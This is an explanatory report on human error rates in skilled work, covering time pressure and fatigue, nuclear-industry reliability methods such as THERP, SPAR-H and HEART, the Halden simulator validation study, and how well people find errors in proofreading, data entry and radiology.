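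The comparison between execution and diagnosis also depends on whether errors are counted per opportunity or per emergency. An operator following a 40-step procedure has 40 opportunities for error, whereas an operator diagnosing a fault may have one. At the Department of Energy's rate for rule-based work, 1 error in 1,000 actions, the operator would make at least one error in the procedure about 4 percent of the time. A diagnosis that failed once in 25 attempts would have an error rate 40 times as high per opportunity, but about the same rate per emergency.

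Stress probably widens the difference in error rates between simple and difficult tasks. In the 1983 edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook, as Panko reproduces it, moderately high stress doubles an experienced worker's error probability on step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five on tasks that require diagnosis and decisions. Swain and Guttmann had said that most probabilities in their draft were extrapolations or judgment, so it would be unwise to treat these multipliers as measurements.

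### Time pressure

A person who is short of time may hurry and do the wrong thing, or do the right thing too late. Xing and colleagues estimate the chance of being late separately, based on how much the time available and the time needed vary. Their evidence includes how long crews took to respond to ruptured steam generator tubes, which let water from the reactor leak into the steam system. They compare response times in real and simulated events, and in simple and complicated ruptures.

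The chance of finishing late can rise very quickly as the available time shrinks, even when the crew's skill stays the same. Suppose a crew needs 10 minutes on average for a task, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes and normally distributed times. The crew will finish late about 2 percent of the time if it has 14 minutes, 16 percent if it has 12, and 50 percent if it has 10.

A crew that knows its time is limited will usually speed up, which can make its decisions less accurate. Psychologists often model a decision as gathering imperfect evidence until there seems to be enough, and a person in a hurry stops sooner. In a simple version, a doctor chooses between two diseases by picking the one that more of the clues favor. The table shows how often the doctor is wrong when each clue has a 70 percent chance of pointing to the right disease, and when the clues are misleading and each has only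 a 40 percent chance.

| Clues examined | Wrong with good clues | Wrong with misleading clues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 60 percent |
| 3 | 22 percent | 65 percent |
| 5 | 16 percent | 68 percent |
| 9 | 10 percent | 73 percent |

More time lowers the error rate when the clues are good, though each extra clue helps less than the one before, and raises it when the clues are misleading. Telling people to slow down is therefore good advice for ordinary work, but much less useful for problems like the journal's hardest cases, unless people use the time to look for a different kind of evidence.

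The physicians in the Microsoft study had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. But Nori and colleagues had asked them to complete as many cases as they could, which encourages speed. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be right more often, though with wide variation. A trade-off between speed and accuracy predicts this pattern, but the reason may instead be that better doctors know which further tests are worth ordering. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same doctors different amounts of time.

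### Interruption and fatigue

Interruptions cause errors mainly by disrupting memory. Someone who stops partway through a procedure has to remember which step came last, and may skip a step or repeat one. The effect depends on timing, since a nurse interrupted halfway through counting tablets may have to start again, while one who has just signed for a completed dose loses little by answering a question. A single multiplier for interruption has to average over these different effects.

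Fatigue is harder to isolate than interruption. An experimenter can interrupt people at random points and compare the steps that follow with uninterrupted ones. Tiring people takes hours, during which they also get more practice, which can mask the effect of fatigue. The Microsoft physicians completed about 36 cases each, or roughly seven hours of work at their average pace. Nori and colleagues shuffled the order of cases for each physician so that fatigue would not always affect the same ones. This keeps the comparison between cases fair, but any effect of fatigue remains in the overall error rate.

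Careful thinking is tiring. Panko argues that people can sustain only for short periods the deliberate reasoning that corrects the ten-cent answer. If so, fatigue should raise error rates most on problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Too little demand also seems to reduce accuracy. Swain and Guttmann's handbook doubles the error probability under very low stress, for both novices and experienced workers.

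### What experience does

Panko reports that novices typically make about twice as many errors as experienced people, and that error rates barely improve after about six months on a task. He calls the rate that remains a floor. The six-month figure comes from Swain and Guttmann. For the two-to-one ratio, he cites five other studies published between 1975 and 1993.

The evidence for the ratio is better than the evidence for the floor. Several studies of different groups, though old, found ratios near two to one. But the handbook divides workers into only two groups, those with less than six months on a task and those with more. Comparing these groups cannot show that improvement stops at six months, and a worker with ten years' experience might still make fewer errors than one with ten months. The handbook also does not apply the ratio in every case. For step-by-step tasks at the best level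 of stress, it gives novices and experienced workers the same error probability.

Testing the ratio directly takes more data than most experiments collect. In Panko's wall task, the experienced students had half the error rate of the undergraduates, but the sample was far too small to test that difference reliably. An 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance would require about 2,100 cells in each group, or 84 people with 25 cells each, and Panko had only 17 experienced people. When errors are common, about 80 attempts in each group would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 20 percent from one of 40 percent. This is why researchers can measure the effect of great difficulty with a few dozen people, while the effect of an extra year's practice on a routine task remains uncertain.

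Experience can also improve speed without improving accuracy. Panko describes a 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people with more spreadsheet experience inspected a spreadsheet faster but found no more of its errors. An employer who measured only errors would see no benefit from experience, even though the experienced staff could in principle have used the time they saved to check the spreadsheet again.

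Experience also helps less when the situation is new. The Microsoft physicians had practiced for a median of 12 years, far longer than six months, and still got an average of 80 percent of the hard cases wrong. The most accurate of them got 59 percent wrong. That is a smaller improvement than on ordinary tasks, where experienced workers make half as many errors as novices. Years of practice teach doctors what patients usually have, and these cases came from a journal that selects unusual ones.

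## How engineers estimate the error rate of a task

An engineer assessing a plant rarely has error counts for the exact task and conditions, and cannot wait for enough failures to accumulate. Engineers usually take the error probability of a similar task, adjust it for the working conditions, and combine the results for all the steps. Their methods differ mainly in how finely they divide the work and how they adjust the probabilities.

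Methods for estimating human error rates grew out of weapons studies at Sandia. According to Kelly and Boring, researchers set up the first human reliability data bank in 1962 and held the first symposium on human reliability in Albuquerque in 1964. By 1967 they could account for how one operator or task affects another. Parts of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) appeared in the NRC's 1975 study of reactor accidents, and the finished version came out in the 1983 edition of Swain and Guttmann's handbook. Its probabilities came from reactor control rooms, bomb-building, chemical processing and expert judgment. Kelly and Boring describe THERP as historically the most widely used method.

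### THERP

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, work through an example in which operators follow a written emergency procedure while water escapes through a small break in a reactor's cooling system. The operators have to keep pressure and temperature within limits, cool the reactor down, and reset some valves when a storage tank runs low.

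The analyst visits the plant, goes through the procedure with the operators, and lists the errors they could make at each step. Some are omissions, such as forgetting the step, and others are errors in carrying it out, such as misreading a meter. The number of opportunities for error depends on how the operator sees the work. In Bell and Swain's example, four valve switches are close together and belong to the same step, so they count one chance of forgetting all four instead of four separate chances. But a similar switch is right beside the fourth, so they add a chance that the operator will use the wrong one.

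This produced a list of 27 possible errors in the control room. The engineers who model the equipment decided that 16 of them would not make the emergency response fail. They set aside two more for separate study because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, leaving nine on the list.

The analyst then looks up a nominal probability for each error in the handbook's tables and adjusts it. Bell and Swain treated the operators as moderately stressed, so they applied the handbook's stress multipliers, two for single steps and five for continuous monitoring. A second operator was in the room, but he was mostly on the telephone directing a colleague elsewhere in the plant, so Bell and Swain assumed he would catch only about half of the first operator's errors. The handbook calls this high dependence. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely.

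| Error | Nominal | Under stress | Missed by both operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to monitor pressure and temperature | 1 percent | 2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Misreading pressure on a chart recorder | 0.6 percent | 3 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Misreading temperature on a digital display | 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.25 percent |
| Misreading the pressure-temperature graph | 1 percent | 5 percent | 2.6 percent |
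| Forgetting to start cooling down | 1 percent | 2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Forgetting to respond to the tank level | 1 percent | 2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Misreading the tank level on a meter | 0.3 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Choosing the wrong valve switches | 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Turning the switches the wrong way | 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent |

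The handbook suggests a rate of 0.01 percent for the last error. Bell and Swain used the upper bound of that estimate to keep the error in the example.

To combine the nine errors, the analyst draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step. The response succeeds only if the operators get through all nine steps without an uncorrected error, so the probability of success is the product of the nine success probabilities, or 91.8 percent. The probability of failure is the remaining 8.2 percent. The same calculation gives a failure probability of about 5 percent with the nominal values and about 15 percent for one stressed operator working alone, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments.

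Engineers then account for recovery factors, which are chances to notice an error before it does harm. In this task, an alarm sounds when the tank runs low. Bell and Swain assumed that ten alarms would be sounding by then, and the handbook gives a 5 percent chance of missing any one of them in that case. The alarm cuts the chance of forgetting the tank from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, but the total falls only from 8.2 to 7.3 percent because the alarm helps with just one of the nine errors.

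Changing the displays helps more. The chart recorder and the graph cause the two most likely errors, and replacing the recorder with a digital display and redrawing the graph would lower the total to 4.2 percent. Bell and Swain let managers decide whether the changes are worth the cost.

Bell and Swain also analyzed the colleague on the other end of the telephone, who had to operate valves on three levels of the plant from memory of spoken instructions. The nominal chance of forgetting a level is 1 percent. Stress doubles it and protective clothing doubles it again, to 4 percent for each level. There was also a 1 percent chance that nobody would order the work, so the chance of at least one failure was about 12 percent. They acknowledge that some analysts might find doubling the figure twice unreasonably pessimistic.

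Each value in the handbook has an error factor that describes its uncertainty. A probability of 1 percent with an error factor of 3 means that the analyst expects the true value to lie between about 0.33 and 3 percent in nine cases out of ten. These ranges are judgments, not statistical confidence limits. Most of the values apply to people following rules. The handbook has a separate model for diagnosis, in which the chance that the whole control room crew will fail to work out what is wrong depends on the time since the first clear sign of trouble.

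Swain and Guttmann (1980) made modest claims for these numbers. Their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* describes them as adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons" among plants.

### SPAR-H

A full THERP analysis requires a specialist and a lot of time, so the NRC developed SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) for its own risk analysts to use. SPAR-H reached its current form in 2005. The analyst starts with an error probability derived from THERP, 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action, and multiplies it by ratings for eight conditions, rather than looking for a matching task in a table.

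| Condition | Adverse ratings | Favorable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Too little: certain failure; barely enough: ×10 | Extra: ×0.1; far more than needed: ×0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: ×5; high: ×2 | None |
| Complexity | High: ×5; moderate: ×2 | Obvious diagnosis: ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low: ×10 for diagnosis, ×3 for action | High: ×0.5 |
| Procedures | Missing: ×50; incomplete: ×20; poor: ×5 | Written around symptoms: ×0.5 for diagnosis |
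| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading: ×50; poor: ×10 | Good: ×0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: certain failure; degraded: ×5 | None |
| Work processes | Poor: ×2 for diagnosis, ×5 for action | Good: ×0.8 for diagnosis, ×0.5 for action |

According to Boring and Blackman, the multipliers typically correspond to normal, degraded and severely degraded performance, with a few for better than normal performance.

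In an example from Kelly and Boring's course, a crew must restore a plant's service water, which cools its equipment. The example assumes the diagnosis is simple enough to ignore. It multiplies a base error rate of 0.001 by 10 because the crew has just enough time, by 2 because the crew is under high stress, and by 5 because the job is highly complex. The result is 0.1, or one failure in ten attempts.

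Multiplying in this way can produce a probability above 1, which is impossible. The 2005 version therefore has a correction for tasks with three or more adverse conditions. If N is the nominal probability and M is the product of the multipliers, then

corrected probability = N × M ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1)

In the example, N is 0.001 and M is 100, so the result is 0.1 ÷ 1.099, or about 0.09. The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result can never exceed 1. Using the odds makes little difference to small probabilities but a big difference to large ones.

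In the revised instructions, *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) apply the correction only if the probability might otherwise exceed 1, which would leave the service water example at 0.1. They also say analysts should include diagnosis by default, because operators rarely act without first interpreting something. The figure of 0.001 applies only to simple actions such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

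Whaley and colleagues advise setting aside a normal amount of time for the action and giving whatever is left to the diagnosis, so the shortage of time would fall on the diagnosis. Following that advice can change the estimate much more than the correction does. With the same three ratings, the diagnosis would have an error probability of 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 1, or certain failure, before the correction and 0.50 after it. The action adds 0.01, for a total of about 0.51.

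But Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one difficulty several times. Stress often results from a lack of time, for example, and a complex job takes longer. An analyst who decided that time was the only real problem would get 0.1 for the diagnosis and 0.001 for the action. Two analysts given the same description of the crew's situation could therefore estimate 1 in 10 and 1 in 2, and each could defend the estimate.

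Favorable ratings cause the opposite problem, an implausibly low probability. For an action with far more time than needed, a highly trained operator, good displays and good work processes, the estimated error probability is about 1 in 800,000. Whaley and colleagues observe that, on average, about one in a million men in their forties dies of a heart attack each hour. At such low probabilities, the operator's sudden death can be about as likely as the error being estimated.

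### HEART

Jeremy Williams, a British ergonomist, published the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the mid-1980s. It is designed for any industry and is quick to use because the analyst assigns the whole task to one of a few generic types.

| Generic task | Nominal probability of error |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
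| Complex, requiring a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practiced and rapid, requiring little skill | 0.02 |
| Restoring or changing a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |
| Completely familiar, well designed and highly practiced, with time to correct errors | 0.0004 |

The analyst then picks from a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each has a maximum multiplier, such as 17 for an unfamiliar situation that matters but seldom occurs, 11 for a shortage of time to detect and correct errors, and 3 for an inexperienced operator. Conditions are rarely as bad as they could be, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies:

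error probability = nominal probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1], with one bracket for each condition

Suppose a technician is following a procedure, with some checking, to put a pump back into service. The nominal error probability is 0.003. The technician is short of time, and the analyst puts the effect at 40 percent of the maximum, so the first bracket is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. The technician is also fairly new, which the analyst puts at 50 percent, so the second bracket is (3 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 2. The estimate is 0.003 × 5 × 2 = 0.03, or 3 percent. If a second analyst put the shortage of time at 80 percent, the estimate would rise to 5.4 percent. Analysts have no scale to guide their choice of these percentages, and a reader of the finished analysis can check the arithmetic but not the judgment.

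The methods also start from different base error rates. A difficult diagnosis might start at 16 percent in HEART, but in SPAR-H it starts at 1 percent, or 5 percent once the analyst has rated it highly complex. The British nuclear industry later developed its own version of HEART, called NARA, which Kelly and Boring date to 2004.

### Predictions and simulator crews

By 2009 there were more than 40 methods for estimating human error rates, by Kelly and Boring's count. NASA had already published a guide to choosing among them, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006), and the NRC had compared several with its own list of good practices. Checking a method's predictions requires observing people as they do the tasks, because comparisons on paper cannot show whether the predictions are accurate.

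Organizations from ten countries compared the predictions of human reliability analysis (HRA) with the performance of crews at a full-scope reactor simulator in Halden, Norway, and *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which the NRC published in 2014, reports the results. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each dealt with four emergencies: a basic and a more complicated version of both a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions for 15 precisely defined ways in which a crew could fail. The operators did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analyzed the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

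In the basic tube rupture scenario, all 14 crews identified the damaged steam generator and isolated it. In the complicated version, the radiation readings that normally help crews identify the damaged generator had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not complete this task as defined. The crews, training and procedures were the same in both versions.

Fourteen crews are enough to test predictions for the hard task but not for the easy one. Seven failures in 14 attempts at the hard task are consistent with a true failure probability of about 23 to 77 percent, so an estimate of 1 percent is clearly wrong. Zero failures in 14 attempts at the easy task are consistent with any probability up to about 19 percent.

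The NRC reports that several analyses gave probabilities that were too low for the hardest tasks, the only ones for which the evidence was strong. One reason was that some teams had left out diagnosis, assuming that a crew that had chosen the right emergency procedure would simply follow it. In the complicated loss of feedwater, two of the three water level readings had failed. The crews could see the trends on their screens, but they were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring feedwater that they did not work out how little water was left. Other teams described such difficulties correctly but still produced a low probability, because their method had no way to turn the description into a higher number.

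The analysts also disagreed with each other, even though they had all received the same detailed scenarios and strict definitions of failure. Their failure probabilities for the same task varied significantly, for easy tasks as well as hard ones. In many cases, they predicted a lower probability for a task the crews found harder than for one the crews found easier. In some analyses, the probabilities for tasks of very different difficulty were less than a factor of ten apart.

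No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low. Regulators often screen tasks with a simple method, on the assumption that it won't underestimate the error rate. Because it can, an analyst might screen out a task that half the crews would fail.

The treatment of dependence was wrong in the other direction. Some crews failed to start an emergency cooling procedure before the steam generators dried out. Using THERP's dependence model, most analysts predicted that a crew that missed this deadline would be quite likely to miss the next one, starting the procedure before the reactor core was damaged. But all of these crews met the second deadline. By then the situation had changed and the crews had new information, whereas the analysts had concentrated on what stayed the same, such as the people, the procedure and the room.

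The study could not properly test whether two teams using the same method would agree, because that requires several teams per method. The NRC examined this question in a smaller study with a US plant, which also looked at whether analysts did better after visiting the plant. In that study too, teams using the same method arrived at different probabilities. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how analysts interpret the situation, and a better table of numbers would not remove it.

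### IDHEAS-ECA

The Halden study found that no method was clearly best. Methods based on multipliers were easier to trace and better at assessing how crews carry out actions. Methods based on describing how a crew might go wrong gave a better picture of diagnosis and decisions, but their probabilities rested on expert judgment. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, set out to combine the two approaches in the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) to reduce the variation between analysts.

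*The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the general framework. In 2022 the NRC published IDHEAS-ECA, a version for judging the seriousness of actual events and equipment faults at plants. The analyst first describes the situation and its critical tasks. A task can fail because the crew fails to detect something, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the action, or coordinate with another team. For each of these five failures that applies, the analyst uses the twenty conditions described in the previous section to set a starting probability and adjust it.

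An analyst using SPAR-H multiplies the ratings together, so three conditions that each double the chance of error raise it eightfold. An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA adds the increases instead. Each doubling adds one to the multiplier, so the same three conditions raise the chance of error fourfold. This choice matters most when several things go wrong at once, and risk assessments are mainly about such situations.

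The analyst then combines the chance of error with the separate estimate of the chance of being late:

total = 1 − (1 − chance of being late) × (1 − chance of error)

In the earlier example, a crew with 14 minutes for a task that takes 10 on average had about a 2 percent chance of finishing late. If the crew also had a 5 percent chance of making an error, its total chance of failure would be 6.9 percent. Estimating the two chances separately avoids one of the ambiguities of SPAR-H, which treats a shortage of time as one of eight multipliers, even though it can overlap with stress and complexity.

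In 2025 the NRC compiled and verified the evidence behind these numbers, but this is different from testing the method's predictions against crews' performance, as the Halden study did for the older methods.

### The dispute over giving human error a number

Some safety researchers think that estimating human error rates is a mistake. Kelly and Boring's course on calculating error probabilities summarizes the objection from Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006). In what Dekker calls the old view, accidents happen because some people are unreliable. In the new view, an error is a symptom of problems with people's tools, tasks and surroundings, and an investigation should start from the error instead of ending there.

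Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, goes further. He argues that people constantly adjust their work to the time, tools and information they have, and that the adjustments that usually bring success sometimes bring failure. In his view, "error" is a label people attach after seeing the outcome, and it is meaningless to give a person an error probability apart from the situation. Hollnagel had developed one of these methods himself, CREAM, published in 1998.

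Accident records give this objection some support. Kelly and Boring report a study of 37 events at nuclear plants that separated errors that set off an event from latent errors, which had been in the system unnoticed. The latent errors included 19 design deficiencies and 18 inadequate procedures, while incorrect operator actions set off events only 7 times. Designers and procedure writers make errors too, but an analysis that estimates only the operator's chance of misreading a display leaves out the chance that someone chose a poor display.

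The course also reprints a 1991 *New Scientist* article in which Mark Tweeddale, a professor of risk engineering at the University of Sydney, compares searching for who is to blame to peeling an onion. The search moves from the person who made the mistake to the people who trained and hired him, then to others behind them, until nothing is left.

Practitioners reply that they are not looking for anyone to blame, as Swain's neutral definition of error shows. They assign an error probability to a task under stated conditions, not to a person, and the probability changes with the conditions. The SPAR-H table fits this reply fairly well, since missing procedures and misleading displays each multiply the chance of error by 50, while fatigue or illness multiplies it by 5. When an analyst finds a high probability, the plant could usually reduce it by fixing something other than the operator.

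Their other argument is practical. Plants depend on operators in emergencies, and someone has to decide which procedures and displays to improve first. An engineer who leaves operators out of a risk assessment in effect assumes that they never fail.

Some practitioners have accepted much of the criticism. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which the NRC developed in the 1990s, assumes that well-trained staff with good procedures fail when the plant's condition and their working conditions combine to make the wrong action look right, and seldom at random. The analyst begins with the expected course of an accident and looks for plausible departures from it, such as early evidence that points strongly to the wrong cause. A panel of experts then estimates the probabilities.

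Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can list the relevant conditions in advance and turn them into a reliable probability. The Halden results partly support each side. Analysts who asked how a crew might go wrong often foresaw what the crews did, so failure was more predictable than a critic might expect. But their richer descriptions did not reliably lead to better probabilities. Most methods also assume a single typical crew, yet crews with the same training and procedures handled the same emergency in quite different ways.

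An estimate is most useful for comparing two versions of the same task. The 8.2 percent in Bell and Swain's example depends on nine table values, two stress multipliers and a guess about how much a man on the telephone would notice, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The advice to replace the chart recorder depends mainly on the claim that people misread it 0.6 percent of the time and a digital display 0.1 percent of the time. An engineer could test that claim with a little over 2,000 readings of each display.

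## How well people find errors, and when checking lowers the error rate

In their analysis of the reactor leak, Bell and Swain assumed that a distracted second operator would catch about half of the first operator's errors. Many people would have guessed a higher rate, because recognizing a wrong answer looks easier than avoiding one. Some checks do reduce errors in skilled work, but others fail badly. The main difference is whether the checker has something reliable to compare the work with, and who or what does the comparing.

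A clerk who compares a typed account number with the number on a form is checking against a reference. An editor who reads a manuscript for mistakes is searching for errors. She has no correct copy to compare with the manuscript, and she doesn't know how many errors it contains or where they are.

Some answers can be checked against the problem itself. In Kahneman's puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Anyone who answers ten cents can check that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, which is wrong. This check takes a few seconds and hardly ever fails, but many people skip it because they feel too sure of their answer.

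### Reading for mistakes

Spelling errors are probably the easiest errors to search for, since readers know most of the correct spellings, but proofreaders still miss many of them. The table gives Panko's estimates of how well one person finds errors when checking every word, formula or line.

| What the person is looking for | Share found |
|---|---|
| Misspelling that makes a nonword ("ther" for "there") | 85 to 95 percent |
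| Misspelling that makes another word ("love" for "live") | About 70 percent |
| Typing or pointing slip in a spreadsheet | 85 to 99 percent |
| Wrong formula in a spreadsheet | 40 to 60 percent |
| Omission or other flaw in a spreadsheet's overall design | About 0 |
| Defect in a program, 2008 estimate | 40 to 60 percent |
| Defect in a program, 2016 estimate | 20 to 40 percent |

Panko later reported detection rates of 81 percent for simple spelling errors and 66 percent for complex ones, close to the first two rows. Detection drops sharply for long words and difficult material.

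For spreadsheets, Panko counts nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found 60 percent of the errors on average, though the rate varied widely. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors, and nobody found them all. Fewer than 10 percent of the developers found each of the three hardest errors. Fewer than 60 percent found even the simplest ones, which is well below the table's 85 to 99 percent for slips. Panko calls the table's numbers rough. He drew them from studies of development as well as testing, so they probably include typing errors that people noticed as they made them.

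The ranking of errors by how hard they are to find is more reliable than the percentages of errors found. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, review an experiment by Teo and Lee-Partridge in which students found mechanical errors most easily, then errors of logic, then omissions. They also describe a study by Galletta and colleagues in which people who could see the formulas did no better than people who saw only the resulting numbers.

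Powell and colleagues' doubts about laboratory spreadsheets apply to these experiments too. Researchers plant a few errors in a small piece of work, while an auditor at a company doesn't know whether a workbook contains a few errors or hundreds.

Panko's two estimates for programs barely overlap, and newer evidence doesn't explain the difference. For the higher estimate, in 2008, he cited an earlier review of his own. For the lower one he cited seven studies published between 1978 and 1997, all more than ten years old by 2008. The seven studies also tested different tasks. Two of them, by Porter and Votta in 1994 and by Porter, Votta and Basili in 1995, had people inspect requirements documents instead of code. In the oldest, by Glenford Myers, experienced programmers found on average about 5 of the 15 known errors in a small program, and some of them ran the program as well as reading it.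 A lone inspector finds between a fifth and three fifths of the defects, and the evidence doesn't support a narrower range. Companies usually inspect code in teams because one person misses so many defects.

Panko concludes that people are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them, because they are 95 to 99 percent accurate when they write formulas but find only about 60 percent of the wrong ones. The practical point is right, but the first percentage is per formula written and the second is per error present. Suppose a developer writes 100 formulas and gets three wrong, and a colleague finds 60 percent of the errors. On average the colleague misses 1.2 of them, which is 40 percent of the errors but only 1.2 percent of the formulas, less than half the developer's error rate. A per-item measure will therefore make checkers look more accurate than the people they check, even when the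 checkers miss a large share of the errors.

### Comparing typed data with the original

Data entry should be an easy case for checking, because a correct copy exists. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of typing questionnaire answers from paper into a spreadsheet. One group typed everything once. Another typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper by eye. The third typed everything twice, and the spreadsheet counted the places where the two copies differed so that the student could correct them. Each student had 30 sheets of 42 items, or 1,260 entries.

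| Method | Errors left per student | Errors left per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Single entry | About 12 | 0.95 percent |
| Single entry with visual checking | About 11 | 0.88 percent |
| Double entry | About 0.4 | 0.03 percent |

Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, and Barchard and Pace found no statistically significant difference between visual checking and no checking. If people in those two groups initially made errors at the same rate, checking by eye removed about 7 percent of the errors. The remaining errors gave two thirds of the visual checkers a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of how well a questionnaire's items agree with one another. Some values were off by more than 0.40.

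These students had the correct values in front of them, so a reference alone is not enough. A student comparing 1,260 entries by eye is searching for about a dozen wrong ones, so nearly every comparison finds no error. With double entry, the computer makes all the comparisons and the student only has to resolve the mismatches.

Reading values aloud falls between visual checking and double entry in accuracy. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (2011), Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues planted errors in 680 spreadsheet entries and had 38 students look for them. Those who checked by eye left 12.4 wrong entries on average. Those who checked the screen while someone else read the paper form aloud left 1.1, and those who used double entry left 0.5. The read-aloud group had only seven people, and its advantage over visual checking was not statistically significant.

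A larger study had less favorable results for reading aloud. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) assigned 412 students to double entry, visual checking, reading aloud with a partner, or reading aloud alone. Double entry was clearly the most accurate, and reading aloud alone was often substantially more accurate than reading with a partner. Where double entry is impractical, Barchard and colleagues now accept visual checking, although Johnson and colleagues, including Barchard, had earlier told researchers to abandon it.

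In the same study, whenever students using double entry left errors, they had made the two copies match each other without checking them against the original sheet of paper. Sometimes they typed a new error into the copy that had been right. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a different person resolve the mismatches.

Trained staff gain less from double entry than students do. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled published error rates for four ways of getting clinical data into a database.

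| Method | Errors per field |
|---|---|
| A person extracts the data from medical records | 6.57 percent |
| A machine scans the form | 0.74 percent |
| A person types the form once | 0.29 percent |
| People type the form twice and resolve the differences | 0.14 percent |

In the table, double entry halves the error rate, whereas in the students' experiment it cut the rate about thirtyfold. The pooled rates come from different studies with different staff and forms, and Garza and colleagues warn that the method of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more, which is as large as the difference between single and double entry. The first row is more informative. Someone who extracts data from a medical record must find and interpret the right entry, and so makes many times more errors than a typist does. Double entry cannot fix those errors, because both typists copy the same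 wrong form.

A residual error rate of zero after double entry means only that the two copies no longer differ. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports initial mismatch rates at four sites of between 0.02 and 2.1 percent of the values entered, affecting between 8 and 44 percent of the participants, and final rates of zero at every site. The database would still contain any value that both typists entered wrongly in the same way, or that a nurse wrote wrongly on the form.

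### Why searches miss errors

Omissions are hard to find because they leave nothing to look at. In Panko's wall experiment, a student who forgot that the crew had two people wrote a labor formula that was correct for a crew of one. A checker who reads that formula sees hours times wages plus benefits, and nothing looks odd. To find the error, she has to check whether every number in the customer's instructions appears in the spreadsheet. For this reason, Panko advises inspectors of software and spreadsheets to understand the requirements before they look at the work, so that they can compare it with a list of what should be there.

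Readers can also look straight at an error without noticing it. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, reviewed experiments from their laboratory that tracked people's eyes as they read sentences with swapped, missing or repeated words. When readers didn't report an error, their eye movements generally showed no trace of it, not even a slight slowdown. This weakens the case for advice such as "read it again carefully", since nothing prompts the reader to be careful at the right place.

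*Proofreading familiar text* reports experiments in which readers found spelling errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones, perhaps because understanding the text took less effort. This contradicts the popular explanation that people cannot proofread text they know well because they see what they expect to see. But writers checking their own work face a different problem, because a false claim they believe will be just as convincing on rereading. Panko and Sprague tested how well students could find errors in their own spreadsheets and concluded that this ability may be limited.

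Finding one error can lead people to stop looking for others. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports a classification by Kim and Mansfield of 1,269 errors that came up at case conferences in a US Army hospital. In 42 percent, the radiologist simply did not report a visible abnormality. In another 22 percent, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. In 7 percent, the abnormality lay outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a series, where the radiologist may not have been paying full attention. These figures are shares of the errors collected, not error rates.

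Checkers who look only where they suspect trouble also miss errors, because most errors give no warning. Panko describes a 1984 study by Allwood of students solving mathematical problems. The students sometimes went back because something seemed wrong, and sometimes reviewed a step as a routine precaution. In the routine reviews, they often found errors they had missed when checking out of suspicion.

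### Rare defects

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of displays did.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013) tested whether experts miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe took 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 normal ones, gave them fictitious names, and added them to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, too little for anyone to notice. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases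 in one session, so half of the images they saw showed cancer.

| | Ordinary work, about 1 percent cancers | Test session, 50 percent cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30 percent | 12 percent |
| Normal images reported as abnormal | 20 percent | 27 percent |

In ordinary work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the test session, seven of those 15 were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight by at least one, so all 15 were visible.

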